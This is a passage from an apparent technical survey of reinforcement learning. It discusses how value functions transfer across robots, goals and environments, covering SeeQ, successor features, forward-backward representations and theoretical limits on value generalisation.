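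1. The policy, a general-purpose robot model called π0.5, proposes eight versions of the next second of movement.
2. SeeQ takes the camera images and the instruction and generates the name of the current subtask, which it updates every two seconds.
3. It then gives each of the eight proposals a value for completing that subtask.
4. The robot follows the proposal with the highest value for half a second, and then the policy makes eight new ones.

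Splitting the task into subtasks makes the values easier to learn. If the only reward came when a shirt was on the rod, it would follow a minute or more of movement, and the usual weaknesses of TD and Monte Carlo targets would be severe. SeeQ instead gives a reward of 1 at the end of each subtask, and its targets never extend past that point.

For the next step, the training target also uses the best of eight movements the policy proposes, rather than the recorded movement. This approximates the maximum in Q-learning, which is impossible to compute exactly over continuous movements. The values then reflect what happens when an agent chooses well among its options, and the robot will use them to make such choices.

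Singh and colleagues first trained SeeQ on about 40,000 recordings of two-armed robots doing 131 tasks. They then fine-tuned it on every target task, using between 97 and 473 recordings, and fine-tuned π0.5 on the same recordings. The table shows the number of successes in 24 trials.

| Task | Policy alone | Policy with SeeQ |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a shirt on a hanger and hanging it up | 10 | 22 |
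| Sealing a food container | 10 | 15 |
| Packing groceries | 9 | 17 |
| Taking apart LEGO blocks and sorting them | 5 | 10 |

Average success rose from 35.4 to 66.7 percent. The groceries came in combinations not found in the training data, so the values carried over to new instructions within a task. But Singh and colleagues did not test a new task without fine-tuning, which they list as future work.

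They also tried different versions of the value function on the shirt task.

| Value function | Successes in 24 trials |
|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 10 |
| Whole-task values, Monte Carlo targets | 9 |
| Whole-task values, TD targets | 12 |
| Subtask values, targets from the recorded movements | 13 |
| SeeQ without subtask names | 8 |
| SeeQ with subtask names in training only | 15 |
| SeeQ without training on other robot tasks | 8 |
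| Small image network trained only on the shirt task | 16 |
| Full SeeQ | 22 |

With 24 trials per version, chance could easily explain the difference between 8 and 10 successes, but not the difference between 8 and 22. PaliGemma's knowledge of images and text therefore didn't help the model choose movements until the model had also trained on a broad range of robot data. Without that training, it did worse than the small network, which had never trained on another robot task. The full system's lead over the small network, 22 successes to 16, is less certain.

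PaliGemma had never processed robot movements before, and Singh and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on a single task made it rely too much on the images. To check this, they measured how much the value changed when its inputs changed slightly. Without the broad robot training, the value was about 3.5 times as sensitive to the images as in the full version, and less sensitive to the movements. The planning networks failed in a similar way. A value that depends mostly on the state can be a good forecast but useless for choosing between eight movements from the same state.

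SeeQ can't find a good movement if the policy never proposes one. It also focuses on the current subtask, so knocking over the next item while packing this one doesn't lower the value, even though it can cause trouble later.

### One encoding for several robots

SeeQ describes every movement with 14 numbers per time step. For each hand, three numbers give the change in position, three give the change in orientation and one controls the gripper. The policy for the LEGO task controls a different model of robot and produces joint angles. Before scoring the policy's proposals, the system uses the geometry of the arms to calculate where those angles would put the hands. The robot then carries out the chosen proposal using the original joint angles. This conversion serves the same purpose as the hand-made mapping in keepaway, but it follows from the robot's geometry, so nobody has to judge which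 actions are alike.

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, describes three of the ways researchers have tried to put the actions of many robots into one format. A designer can keep each robot's own format and train a small adapter to translate it for a shared network. A simpler method is to pad every action with zeros to the length of the longest one and mark the unused places with a mask. The third method gives each place in the action a fixed physical meaning, such as the opening of the left gripper, and each robot fills in only the places that apply to it.

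*TD-MPC2* (2023), which introduced an agent for many simulated control tasks, masks the unused places in each action list to keep errors there out of the TD targets used to learn values. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses the same format for 210 control tasks, with 16 numbers per action. But padding only makes the action lists equally long, so the third number may control a knee in one robot and a gripper in another.

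Fixed meanings avoid that confusion. In *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), the shared format has 40 places for hand movements. The Tianji-Wuji robot uses all 40, plus 14 for its arm joints, while the Unitree G1 humanoid uses 14 of the hand places. Several robots can provide training data for the places they share, but the other places get data from only one robot. *Green-VLA* (2026) uses a common layout to train a single policy for humanoids, wheeled robots and fixed arms.

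Another option is to turn movements into tokens, a fixed set of codes like those a language model uses for pieces of words. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model trained on such tokens learned the rough structure of movements but lost fine detail about their timing and size. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) describes a model that infers codes from video, based on the movement between frames. Given a code from one body and images of another, the model predicted a similar movement. When the codes were learned from the robots' recorded commands instead, the predicted hands and grippers hardly moved. The researchers judged these results from example videos. The model predicts what will happen but does not score it.

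The action format can determine whether anything learned on one robot carries over to another. *SPACE* (2026) trained policies on recordings from one type of robot arm, the UR5, and ran them on another, the FR3. A policy that had learned the UR5's control commands never completed a cloth-handling task, because the FR3 did not reach far enough. A policy that had learned how the hand actually moved succeeded in 92 percent of trials when an adapter turned the desired movement into commands for the FR3, and in none without the adapter.

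A shared action format can reduce the amount of data a new robot needs. The model in *Beyond Data Scaling* shares only the places in the format that have the same physical meaning across robots. It succeeded in 49.5 percent of trials on a new humanoid after fine-tuning on 20 percent of the available recordings. An earlier system, GR00T-N1.6, succeeded in 47.6 percent after fine-tuning on all of them. The two systems differ in several other ways, so it is unclear how much the action format contributed.

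These results are for policies. For action values, the most detailed evidence comes from *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026). In that paper, Abe, Osa and colleagues trained one Q-function and one policy for 16 simulated walking robots with two, four or six legs. The network receives a description of each body and combines the readings from its joints and feet into a summary of fixed size. A separate encoder does the same for the action. The policy learns to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage.

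Shared training on recordings of expert walking worked as well as training each robot separately. When 70 percent of the data came from early, clumsy attempts, shared training scored slightly lower on average (37.6 against 39.4), but the scores of individual robots changed much more. The four-legged Unitree Go2 rose from 13.8 to 52.4, while the two-legged G1 fell from 78.9 to 0.9. Abe and colleagues found that different robots often required opposite changes to the policy's weights, especially when their bodies were very different. The two-legged robots probably lost the most because the data included few robots with similar bodies.

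The shared action values do not seem to have been the main problem. In their remedy, Abe and colleagues kept one Q-function for all 16 robots but updated the policy separately for each group of similar bodies. The average score rose to 52.0, well above the score for separate training. Part of the gain came from more policy updates, since a version with as many updates but no groups reached 44.2. Grouping also improved plain imitation, which uses no values.

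*Cloak* (2026), in a review of such systems, notes that even with a shared format, supporting a new robot usually takes new training data or another learned component. Abe and colleagues tested this by leaving one robot out of the shared training and then fine-tuning on it. They report learning curves for three robots, one four-legged and two two-legged. All three learned to walk sooner than when trained from scratch, but each still needed recordings of its own body.

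## Giving the evaluation function the goal or the world as an input

When the goal in the six-cell corridor moved from cell 6 to cell 1, the old table of values became useless because the goal was built into its numbers. A designer can avoid this by making the goal an input, so that one function scores states for many goals. The function can also take a sample of how the current world behaves as an input, but this idea is newer and less reliable.

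### One function for many goals

Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators in 2015. Such a function, V(s, g), estimates the value of state s when the goal is g. The goal can be a cell number, a position, a picture or, for some robots, a sentence. In the corridor, the number of moves to the goal is d = |s − g|, and the formula 0.9^(d − 1) gives the best values for every goal. A network trained on goals in cells 1, 2, 4 and 6 may learn this pattern and give good values for a goal in cell 5, though this is not guaranteed.

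Training needs successes for many goals, but an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal it is aiming for. Suppose an agent has to reach cell 6. It starts in cell 3, moves to 4, back to 3 and then to 2, and runs out of time. Every reward is 0. But if we change the goal in the record to cell 2, the last step earns 1 and the run becomes an example of how to reach cell 2. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that this goal relabelling is legitimate because the goal doesn't affect what the actions do, so the recorded transitions are equally valid for another goal. Since the agent chose those actions while pursuing a different goal, training needs a method that can learn from another policy's data, such as Q-learning.

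The most common version, Hindsight Experience Replay (Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), relabels some of the stored steps with a goal the agent actually reached, such as the final state of the run. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) points out that this also orders training from easy to hard, because the first relabelled goals are ones that random movement can reach, and later ones get closer to the intended goals as the agent improves.

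Hindsight Experience Replay assumes that a goal is either achieved or not, and that a program can compute from any state a goal which that state achieves. The goal "be in cell 2" meets both conditions, but "tidy the kitchen without waking anyone" does not, because a tidy kitchen looks the same whether or not the robot woke someone.

### Distance to the goal as a value

Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a goal-reaching critic without a hand-written reward. The critic in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) consists of two networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a goal. The score is the negative distance between the two lists, so a shorter distance gives the action a higher score.

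To train the critic, the program pairs a step from a recorded run with a later state from the same run, which serves as the matching goal. States from other runs serve as wrong answers. Training moves the lists for matching pairs closer together and the others further apart, while a policy network learns to choose actions with high scores.

Networks for this kind of work usually have about four layers. Wang and colleagues increased the depth to 64 and got scores 2 to 5 times as high in robotic manipulation, more than 20 times as high in long mazes and more than 50 times as high with simulated humanoids. Performance often improved in jumps. A humanoid with 4-layer networks threw itself towards the goal, one with 16 layers walked upright, and one with 256 layers learned to vault over a maze wall. The largest test used 1,024 layers in the critic's networks but only 512 in the policy, because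 a deeper policy made training unstable.

The critic's values show part of the reason. In a maze where the agent first had to walk away from the goal, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall. The 64-layer critic's values followed the route through the maze. The deeper critic had learned something like the number of moves to the goal, the measure of distance that carried over in the corridor.

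Depth also helped with unfamiliar goals. Wang and colleagues trained a four-legged agent only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on longer trips in the same maze. The 4-layer networks reached only the nearest goal, 4 units away, while the 64-layer networks sometimes reached the furthest. This is good evidence that depth helps with new combinations of start and goal, but the experiment didn't test new mazes or bodies. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* notes that all the results come from simulation and that nobody has tested the method under widely varied conditions. Extra depth also brought little benefit when the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of exploring.

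A robot can also measure how far it is from a goal given as a picture. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from video to turn camera images into lists of numbers. A second model, trained on recordings of one type of robot arm, predicts how these numbers will change when the arm moves. The robot compares many possible sequences of movements, picks the one whose predicted numbers are closest to those of the goal picture, carries out the first movement and plans again.

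A new goal then requires only a new picture, but progress toward the goal doesn't always make the scene look more like that picture. To put a cup in a closed cupboard, the robot must first open the door, which can make the scene look less like the goal. Meta's researchers supplied intermediate pictures for tasks that required the arm to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The predictions are specific to one kind of arm, so a robot with a different body would need a new prediction model.

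### Separating rewards from consequences

Many tasks involve several things that the agent should collect or avoid, and their importance changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, φ·w. The features φ describe what happens in a step, and the weights w give the worth of each feature. The action value then splits in the same way:

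```
Q(s,a) = E[ φ1·w + γ·φ2·w + γ²·φ3·w + ... ]
       = E[ φ1 + γ·φ2 + γ²·φ3 + ... ] · w
       = ψ(s,a) · w
```

Here φ1, φ2 and φ3 are the features of successive steps, and E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The weights can move outside the brackets because they are the same at every step. The remaining part, ψ, holds the successor features, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect. TD learning can estimate ψ just as it estimates values, with the features in place of the reward.

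Suppose an apple is in cell 1 of the corridor and a pear is in cell 6, and reaching either one ends the run. The first feature is 1 on the step that reaches the apple, and the second is 1 on the step that reaches the pear. The table shows the successor features, with γ = 0.9, for an agent in cell 3 that takes one chosen step and then tosses a coin to decide each later step.

| First step | Apple | Pear | Value if both are worth 1 | Value if the pear is worth 2 |
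|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6176 | 0.0946 | 0.712 | 0.807 |
| Right | 0.2102 | 0.3725 | 0.583 | 0.955 |

When the pear's worth doubles, stepping right becomes better than stepping left. The agent can work this out with two multiplications and an addition for each action, without new training.

These values still assume that the agent chooses its moves by coin toss, which is a poor policy for either task. Barreto and colleagues instead store successor features for several good policies. The agent calculates each action's value under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Suppose one stored policy always takes the agent to the apple and another always takes it to the pear. If both fruits are worth 1, stepping left from cell 3 is worth 0.9 under the first policy and stepping right is worth 0.81 under the second, so the agent goes left. From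 cell 4 it goes right. The agent always walks to the nearer fruit, which it wouldn't do by following either stored policy alone.

Barreto and colleagues prove that if the stored values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every old policy from every state. If the values are wrong by up to ε, it can fall short by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.9. A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one for the new task:

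```
loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ( largest feature size × distance from w to the nearest old w  +  ε )
```

This supports the intuition that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has already solved, but the bound can be very loose. In the fruit example, the old weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new weights are (1, 1), a distance of 1 from each. The formula therefore allows a loss of 20 even with exact values, although no run can earn more than 1 and the actual loss is zero.

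Barreto and colleagues tested successor features in a four-room world, where an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in a series of 250 tasks, each with new rewards. The method more than doubled the average return of an earlier method that also reused old policies. In another test, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so they already included the 8 that the arm had not practised.

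If the new reward depends on something the features leave out, no choice of w can express it exactly. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold in that case.

Changes to the world's rules or the agent's actions require more learning than new goals do. If someone shuts the door between cells 3 and 4, the stored features still predict that an agent in cell 3 will get a pear, so it can get stuck at the door like the agent with the old table of values. Changing w can't correct this prediction, because w describes what a pear is worth, not whether the agent can get one. A new action, such as a two-cell step, has no entry in ψ, so the agent has to learn one.

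### Answering any reward in one world

Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, remove the need to choose features in advance. They start from the successor measure, which gives the discounted time that the agent will spend in each future state. Multiplying these times by the rewards in those states and adding up the results gives the action value. The method approximates the successor measure with two networks, F and B:

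```
time in state x  ≈  F(s,a,z) · B(x) × (share of x in the data)
z                =  average of B(x) × reward(x) over the data
Q(s,a)           ≈  F(s,a,z) · z
```

The list z both summarises the reward and selects a policy. The policy for a given z picks the action with the highest F·z. The networks can train on recorded movement without any rewards. When a person later supplies a reward function, the program calculates z once and the agent can act. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this approach can in theory represent any reward, while successor features are limited to their fixed set of features. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies it to humanoid robots, which can receive either a reward or a motion to imitate.

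Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, found that the theory is exact for every reward only if z has at least as many numbers as there are pairs of states and actions. A corridor with six cells and two actions needs 12, and a robot with continuous positions needs infinitely many, which no real network can provide. With fewer numbers, the error in the optimal action values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. This rules out a guarantee for all rewards, though the rewards people care about may not be among those with large errors.

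Training may not settle on the right answer either, because F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F. In a world with only three states, clear errors remained after 100,000 training steps. Zheng and colleagues avoided this circular dependence by learning F and B only for the policy that had produced the data, then improving on that policy once. Their simpler method scored higher than the original in eight of ten test domains, though several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In one domain with a four-legged agent, the score rose from 246 to 645. But a single improvement may not be enough when the best behaviour is many improvements away from the recorded one.

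"Any reward" also covers only objectives that are sums of rewards on single steps. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the method is generally suboptimal for broader objectives, which may require a random mixture of actions. Like successor features, F describes the consequences of actions in only one world.

### When the world changes

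Training on many worlds at once can make matters worse. Suppose a door is on the left in half of the recorded buildings and on the right in the rest. If the agent can't tell which building it is in, F learns an average of the two futures. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting policy can be wrong in every building, including those in the training data.

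Bobrin and colleagues gave F a description of the world as another input. The agent first explores at random, without rewards, and a network compresses the record of states and actions into a short list of numbers. The network is trained to make these numbers useful for predicting the next state, so they have to capture things like the position of a wall or the direction of the wind. B stays the same for all worlds. In a second version, they also gave each kind of world its own region of z, to keep the policies for different worlds separate.

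The table shows results in worlds that were not used in training. The friction test used values of 0.1 to 0.3, while training used 0.4 to 1.0. Higher scores are better, and the wind test uses a different scale from the others.

| Input to F | New room layouts | New mazes | New wind directions | Lower friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the world | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| An identity number for each world | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
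| Inferred description | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Inferred description and separate regions | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The identity numbers worked very well in the training worlds, with scores such as 0.90 for room layouts and 780 for wind, but a new world has a number that the network has never seen. An inferred description, by contrast, can place a new wind between two familiar ones. However, the tests cover only a few kinds of change, and random exploration may not reveal enough about a more complicated world.

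Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed that these models collapse when they train on several worlds without such a description. They also had a simulated humanoid copy recorded motions under varying wind and gravity. Within the training range, a model trained without variation had a tracking error of 117. Training with variation raised the error to 133, and adding an inferred description lowered it to 122. Outside the range, the three errors were 195, 152 and 146, so most of the improvement there came from varied training.

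Their full system, MetaBFM, can either follow a policy trained on known rewards or work out z from the rewards it receives in a new task. Grigsby and colleagues trained a two-legged walker on 10,000 variations of its body and surroundings, rewarding only walking. On new variations, the policy trained on known rewards walked well but failed to learn from rewards for walking backwards or crouching. When the system worked out z instead, it kept improving on these tasks over many attempts.

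MetaBFM's results were weaker in MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It matched a standard method on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out ones, regardless of how it chose its actions. It could still learn to move the arm to a hidden target in all 50 environments, so it could learn a new reward for a familiar movement but not an unfamiliar manipulation skill.

### Values from examples in context

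The systems above compress experience into a description and pass it to a trained value function. *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the experience directly into the input of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The input lists examples of states, rewards and next states from a policy's recent experience, along with one more state to evaluate. The network calculates values afresh from each set of examples without changing its weights. These values depend on the policy that produced the examples. A critic can also adapt to a new policy if it is given a description of that policy.

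He and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this by constructing suitable weights. Each layer performs one TD update:

```
v(s) ← v(s) + α · Σ_j (TD error at example j) · exp(s_j · s / δ)
```

The last factor measures how similar state s is to the state s_j in example j, and the temperature δ controls how quickly the similarity changes. All values start at 0, so each TD error in the first layer equals the reward. If α is 0.1 and an example has a reward of 1 and a similarity of 0.5 to s, it raises the value of s by 0.05. Thirty layers perform 30 such updates.

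In the main experiment, He and colleagues used five MetaWorld domains, such as placing an object on a shelf or pressing a button. They kept the constructed weights and trained only the scaling of the updates. For each domain, they trained on a policy with heavy random noise in its actions and tested on the same policy with less noise. The TD error fell in all five domains, but this shows only that the method works at different noise levels in a domain it has trained on.

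In a separate experiment, He and colleagues tested transfer by training the scaling in one domain and running the network in the other four without retraining. In transfers among four of the domains, the TD error generally fell, though a network trained on the basic pick-and-place task began to diverge on a plate-sliding task late in training. Transfer to and from the fifth domain, button pressing, failed. The researchers had set δ to 2.5 for button pressing and 10 for the other four domains. No single setting suited all five, and the network could not adjust δ from the examples.

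This is evidence that one set of weights can estimate values in several domains, but the domains were closely related. They all used the same simulated arm and described the state with 39 numbers. He and colleagues measured whether successive values agreed with the rewards, and only for the early part of each run. Later in one pick-and-place run, the typical TD error reached about 10, with values around 100. The estimates also contain a constant offset, which doesn't affect the ranking of states.

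The network's procedure for calculating values is the main thing that carries over to a new domain, and the examples supply the facts about that domain. The network evaluates the policy in those examples and does not choose actions.

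## Why values carry over less easily than policies or models

When someone shuts a door or moves the goal in the six-cell corridor, many of the stored values become wrong, while a model of the corridor needs one small correction or none. A policy can also stay correct when the values change. If the corridor grows to 12 cells with the goal still at the right-hand end, "step right" remains the best choice in every cell, but the value of cell 2 falls from 0.729 to 0.387.

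Researchers have offered several explanations for this pattern. Values may depend on facts that an agent doesn't need when choosing actions, they may be harder for a network to represent, and training may introduce errors that build up over long tasks. Sometimes the environments have too little in common, and policies also fail to carry over.

### Facts that acting does not require

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives the clearest example, using Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. In one of the games, Ninja, the player sees only part of the level at a time. Two levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, and the correct move in both is to go right. But a trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the goal. With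 a discount factor of γ = 0.99, for example, the opening is worth 10 × 0.99^24 = 7.9 in the short level and 10 × 0.99^50 = 6.1 in the long one.

The short level has a black background and the long one a blue background, but nothing in the visible arrangement shows which is longer. A network can therefore reduce its training error by linking black to high values and blue to low ones, which is useless in a new level. Raileanu and Fergus trained an agent on 200 levels with PPO, a standard algorithm, and it gave the opening of the short level a higher value. In another test, its estimates rose almost linearly during a level. The images alone don't show how many steps remain, so the network had probably memorised details of the training levels.

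Agents of this kind usually use one network for both the policy and the values, so features that the network learns for predicting values can also affect the agent's actions. To look for this effect, the researchers trained agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. The agents with larger errors in their predicted values at the end of training did better on new levels. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a larger set of levels is harder to memorise and also gives more varied practice. The number of levels could therefore have caused both the larger errors and the better performance.

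Using separate networks for the policy and the values gives a better test. Earlier researchers had found that this alone leads to poor training, because the policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy. Raileanu and Fergus therefore had the policy network predict advantages as well, while a second network learned the values. Advantages vary less with the length of a level than values do. In cell 2 of the two corridors, the values differ by 0.34. The advantage of stepping left differs by only 0.065 (−0.139 in the short corridor and −0.074 in the long one), and the advantage of stepping right is 0 in both.

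The table gives average scores over the 16 games, with PPO's score set to 100.

| Method | 200 training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one shared network | 100 | 100 |
| PPG, separate training phases, but values still shape the policy network | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| Separate networks, policy network predicts advantages | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| The same, with features that hide the order of events | 132.2 | 163.7 |

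PPG did best on the training levels but worse than the separate networks on new ones, as one would expect if learning values ties the policy to particular levels. Raileanu and Fergus also tried two intermediate designs on four of the games. In one, the policy network of the separate pair predicted values instead of advantages, and in the other, a single shared network predicted both values and advantages. Neither did as well on new levels as the full design, so the gain seems to depend on keeping value training away from the policy's features. The method in the last row also trains the policy network so that its features don't reveal which of two images came first in a run, but the extra gain is smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

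This remedy protects the policy but doesn't make the values more general. The separate value network still produced the straight-line pattern, so it had probably memorised the levels too. That does no harm here, because the agent uses its values only during training, but it would matter for an agent that used them to choose moves in a new level.

Raileanu and Fergus expect the largest gains in tasks where the agent sees only part of the state, has a goal to reach and needs a varying number of steps, but they had no firm theoretical explanation of why predicting advantages helps. With Abe and colleagues' walking robots, however, the main problem seems to have been the shared policy rather than the values.

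### Simple rules can produce complicated values

An agent that sees the whole state may still have trouble computing the state's value. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives a small example. The state is a row of bits. An action flips two of them, and the agent gets a reward when all the bits are 0. The agent can reach the reward from 1010 in one action, but can never reach it from 1011, because flipping two bits never makes an odd number of ones even. The value of a state is therefore positive only if its number of ones is even.

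A program can apply the rules by changing only two bits, but it must take account of every bit to find the value. Zhu and colleagues express this difference in terms of circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute the transitions and rewards using a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Provably, no such circuit can tell whether the number of ones is even, which determines whether the reward is within reach. Yet an agent can act perfectly well without working this out, by flipping two ones whenever there are two.

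"Hard" here means only that circuits with a fixed number of layers and these three kinds of gate can't do the check. The winning rule for Nim consists of the same kind of check, which any computer can do quickly by going through the bits one at a time. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) point out that ordinary neural networks with a few layers can represent the values in the larger family of tasks that Zhu and colleagues studied. Feng and Zhong therefore looked for tasks with a wider gap.

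In one of their families, each state contains a logic circuit and a list of the values of its nodes, all unknown at the start. The agent picks a node, and the environment fills in that node's value if the node's inputs are already known. The agent earns 1 if the output node turns out to be 1. For example, a circuit might have four nodes:

1. The constant 1
2. The constant 0
3. NOT node 2
4. Node 1 AND node 3, which is the output

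The agent does best by computing the nodes in order. Node 3 is 1, so the output is 1 and the agent gets its reward. If node 2 were the constant 1 instead, the output would be 0. The same policy would still be optimal, but the value of the starting state would fall from 1 to 0. The agent can follow the policy without knowing the circuit's output in advance, but the starting value is that output. The model is simple too, because each action fills in at most one node.

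Finding the output of a circuit is a P-complete problem. A computer can solve it in polynomial time, but most researchers believe that doing many steps in parallel can't greatly speed it up. A network with a fixed number of layers has to do most of its work in parallel. Feng and Zhong prove that such a network, with layers of polynomial size, can't represent the values for this family if, as conjectured, TC⁰ ≠ P. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with the help of majority-vote gates.

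In another of their families, the policy is also hard to represent. The agent receives a logical formula and can give up at once for a reward of 0.5. Otherwise, it sets the variables to true or false one by one and receives 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Setting a variable and checking the finished formula are easy, but the best first action depends on whether any setting makes the formula true. This question, called 3-SAT, is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and that a polynomial-time method for solving 3-SAT would provide one for every other problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. The result for neural networks depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NP.

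Together, the two families suggest that the model is the easiest to represent, the policy is harder, and the value is the hardest. The order of policy and value holds quite generally. As long as the number of actions is moderate, the optimal policy is never much harder to represent than the optimal action values, because an agent that has those values only needs to pick the action with the highest one. But Feng and Zhong acknowledge that the model can be the hardest of the three, as in a world with complicated transitions and no rewards, where every value is 0.

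These theorems also describe worst cases, so they don't show how complicated values are in chess, driving or cooking. They apply to a network that answers in a single pass, but a program that searches ahead or a critic that writes out its reasoning before scoring can do more calculation for a difficult state.

Some evidence comes from less artificial tasks. Feng and Zhong trained networks of several sizes to reproduce the transitions, rewards, policy and action values for four simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Relative to each quantity's variation, the errors were always largest for the action values and smallest for the transitions and rewards. Zhu and colleagues also found the largest errors in the action values in five such environments, though they did not test policies. However, both teams used trained agents in place of perfect ones, so some of the difficulty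 may come from mistakes in the values the networks had to copy. Their results show that values are harder to fit, which usually means that learning them takes more data. But both teams worked within one environment at a time, so they did not test whether values carry over to a new one.

### Errors that build up over long tasks

Even when a network can represent the right values, training may not find them. In TD learning, an error in one state's value can spread to all the states before it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, studied this with a simulated combination lock, a row of states with two actions each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, and rewards are not discounted.

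They compared ordinary TD targets with 64-step targets, which add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. In a lock with 4,096 states, information from the end passes through about 4,096 estimates to reach the start with ordinary targets, but only about 64 with 64-step targets. If each estimate added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the errors would total about 41 with ordinary targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets.

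An error of 41 matters most near the start. In the first state, the wrong action wastes only one step, so the two action values differ by 1 when both are around −4,000. In the thousandth state, the wrong action wastes a thousand steps, so the right action would still have the higher value even with a much larger error. Park and colleagues found that the errors grew with distance from the end, so they were largest where the action values differed least.

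As the researchers lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, the agent with ordinary targets got worse faster than the one with 64-step targets. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all. The two agents had similar TD errors, but the values learned from ordinary targets were much less accurate. A low TD error is therefore poor evidence that values are accurate over a long task. This weakens the evidence for the transformer that estimates values from examples, since He and colleagues judged it by its TD error.

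Park and colleagues then tested four standard methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, including rearranging eight cubes and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. Each task had up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the cubes. Increasing the network to 591 million parameters didn't solve the problem, but TD targets that covered more steps improved the results on many tasks without any change to the network. Contrastive learning, which doesn't use TD targets, did much better than the TD methods in the maze.

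Long tasks are hard for policies too. Plain imitation, which uses no values, also failed with the cubes. The researchers improved it by splitting the policy in two, with one part choosing an intermediate target and the other choosing the movements to reach it. SHARSA, a method that combined a split policy with longer steps between value estimates, was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, but it did not master them. SeeQ's subtask rewards shorten the task for a robot's value function in a similar way.

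Shortening the task can make a learner prefer the worse policy. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a task where a greedy action earns 1 at every step but brings a large penalty at the end. Suppose the agent can take it 11 times and the penalty is 20. Always being greedy earns 11 − 20 = −9, while never being greedy earns 0. A learner that counts only the rewards within the first 11 steps misses the penalty, so it prefers the greedy policy however much data it has.

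The example applies to methods that ignore everything after the cut-off. The 64-step targets add a value estimate for the state where the segment ends, so the penalty can still affect the values of earlier states if the state records whether the agent has been greedy. The weakness of these targets, as Park and colleagues note, is that they use the rewards from the recorded actions, and so assume that those actions were close to the best ones over short stretches.

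The robot experiments also left out goals unlike the training data. They show how values can be wrong in the domain where the agent learned them, and such values are a poor starting point for any other domain.

### Environments that look similar but share too little

Policies and values both carry over when two environments are similar enough. Suppose a task takes H steps and its total reward is always between 0 and 1. If the reward for the same step differs by at most ξ_r between the environments, and the transition probabilities by at most ξ_tr (in total variation distance), a classical result limits how much the value of any policy can change:

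```
difference in value ≤ H · ξ_r + H · ξ_tr
```

If two 50-step tasks have identical transitions and their rewards differ by at most 0.001 at each step, their values differ by at most 0.05. If the rewards can differ by 0.02, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible values, so it guarantees nothing.

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that learning can become extremely slow once the differences reach about 1/H. They construct environments with the same states, actions and transitions, and with slightly different rewards. Each environment is easy to solve by itself, and there is a policy that is best in all of them from the starting state. The learner can even ask a simulator about any state it likes. Despite all this, finding a policy whose average value is within 1/4 of the best simple (linear) policy can take a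 number of queries on the order of:

```
min( |A|^H , 2^d )
```

Here |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is around 10^15 queries.

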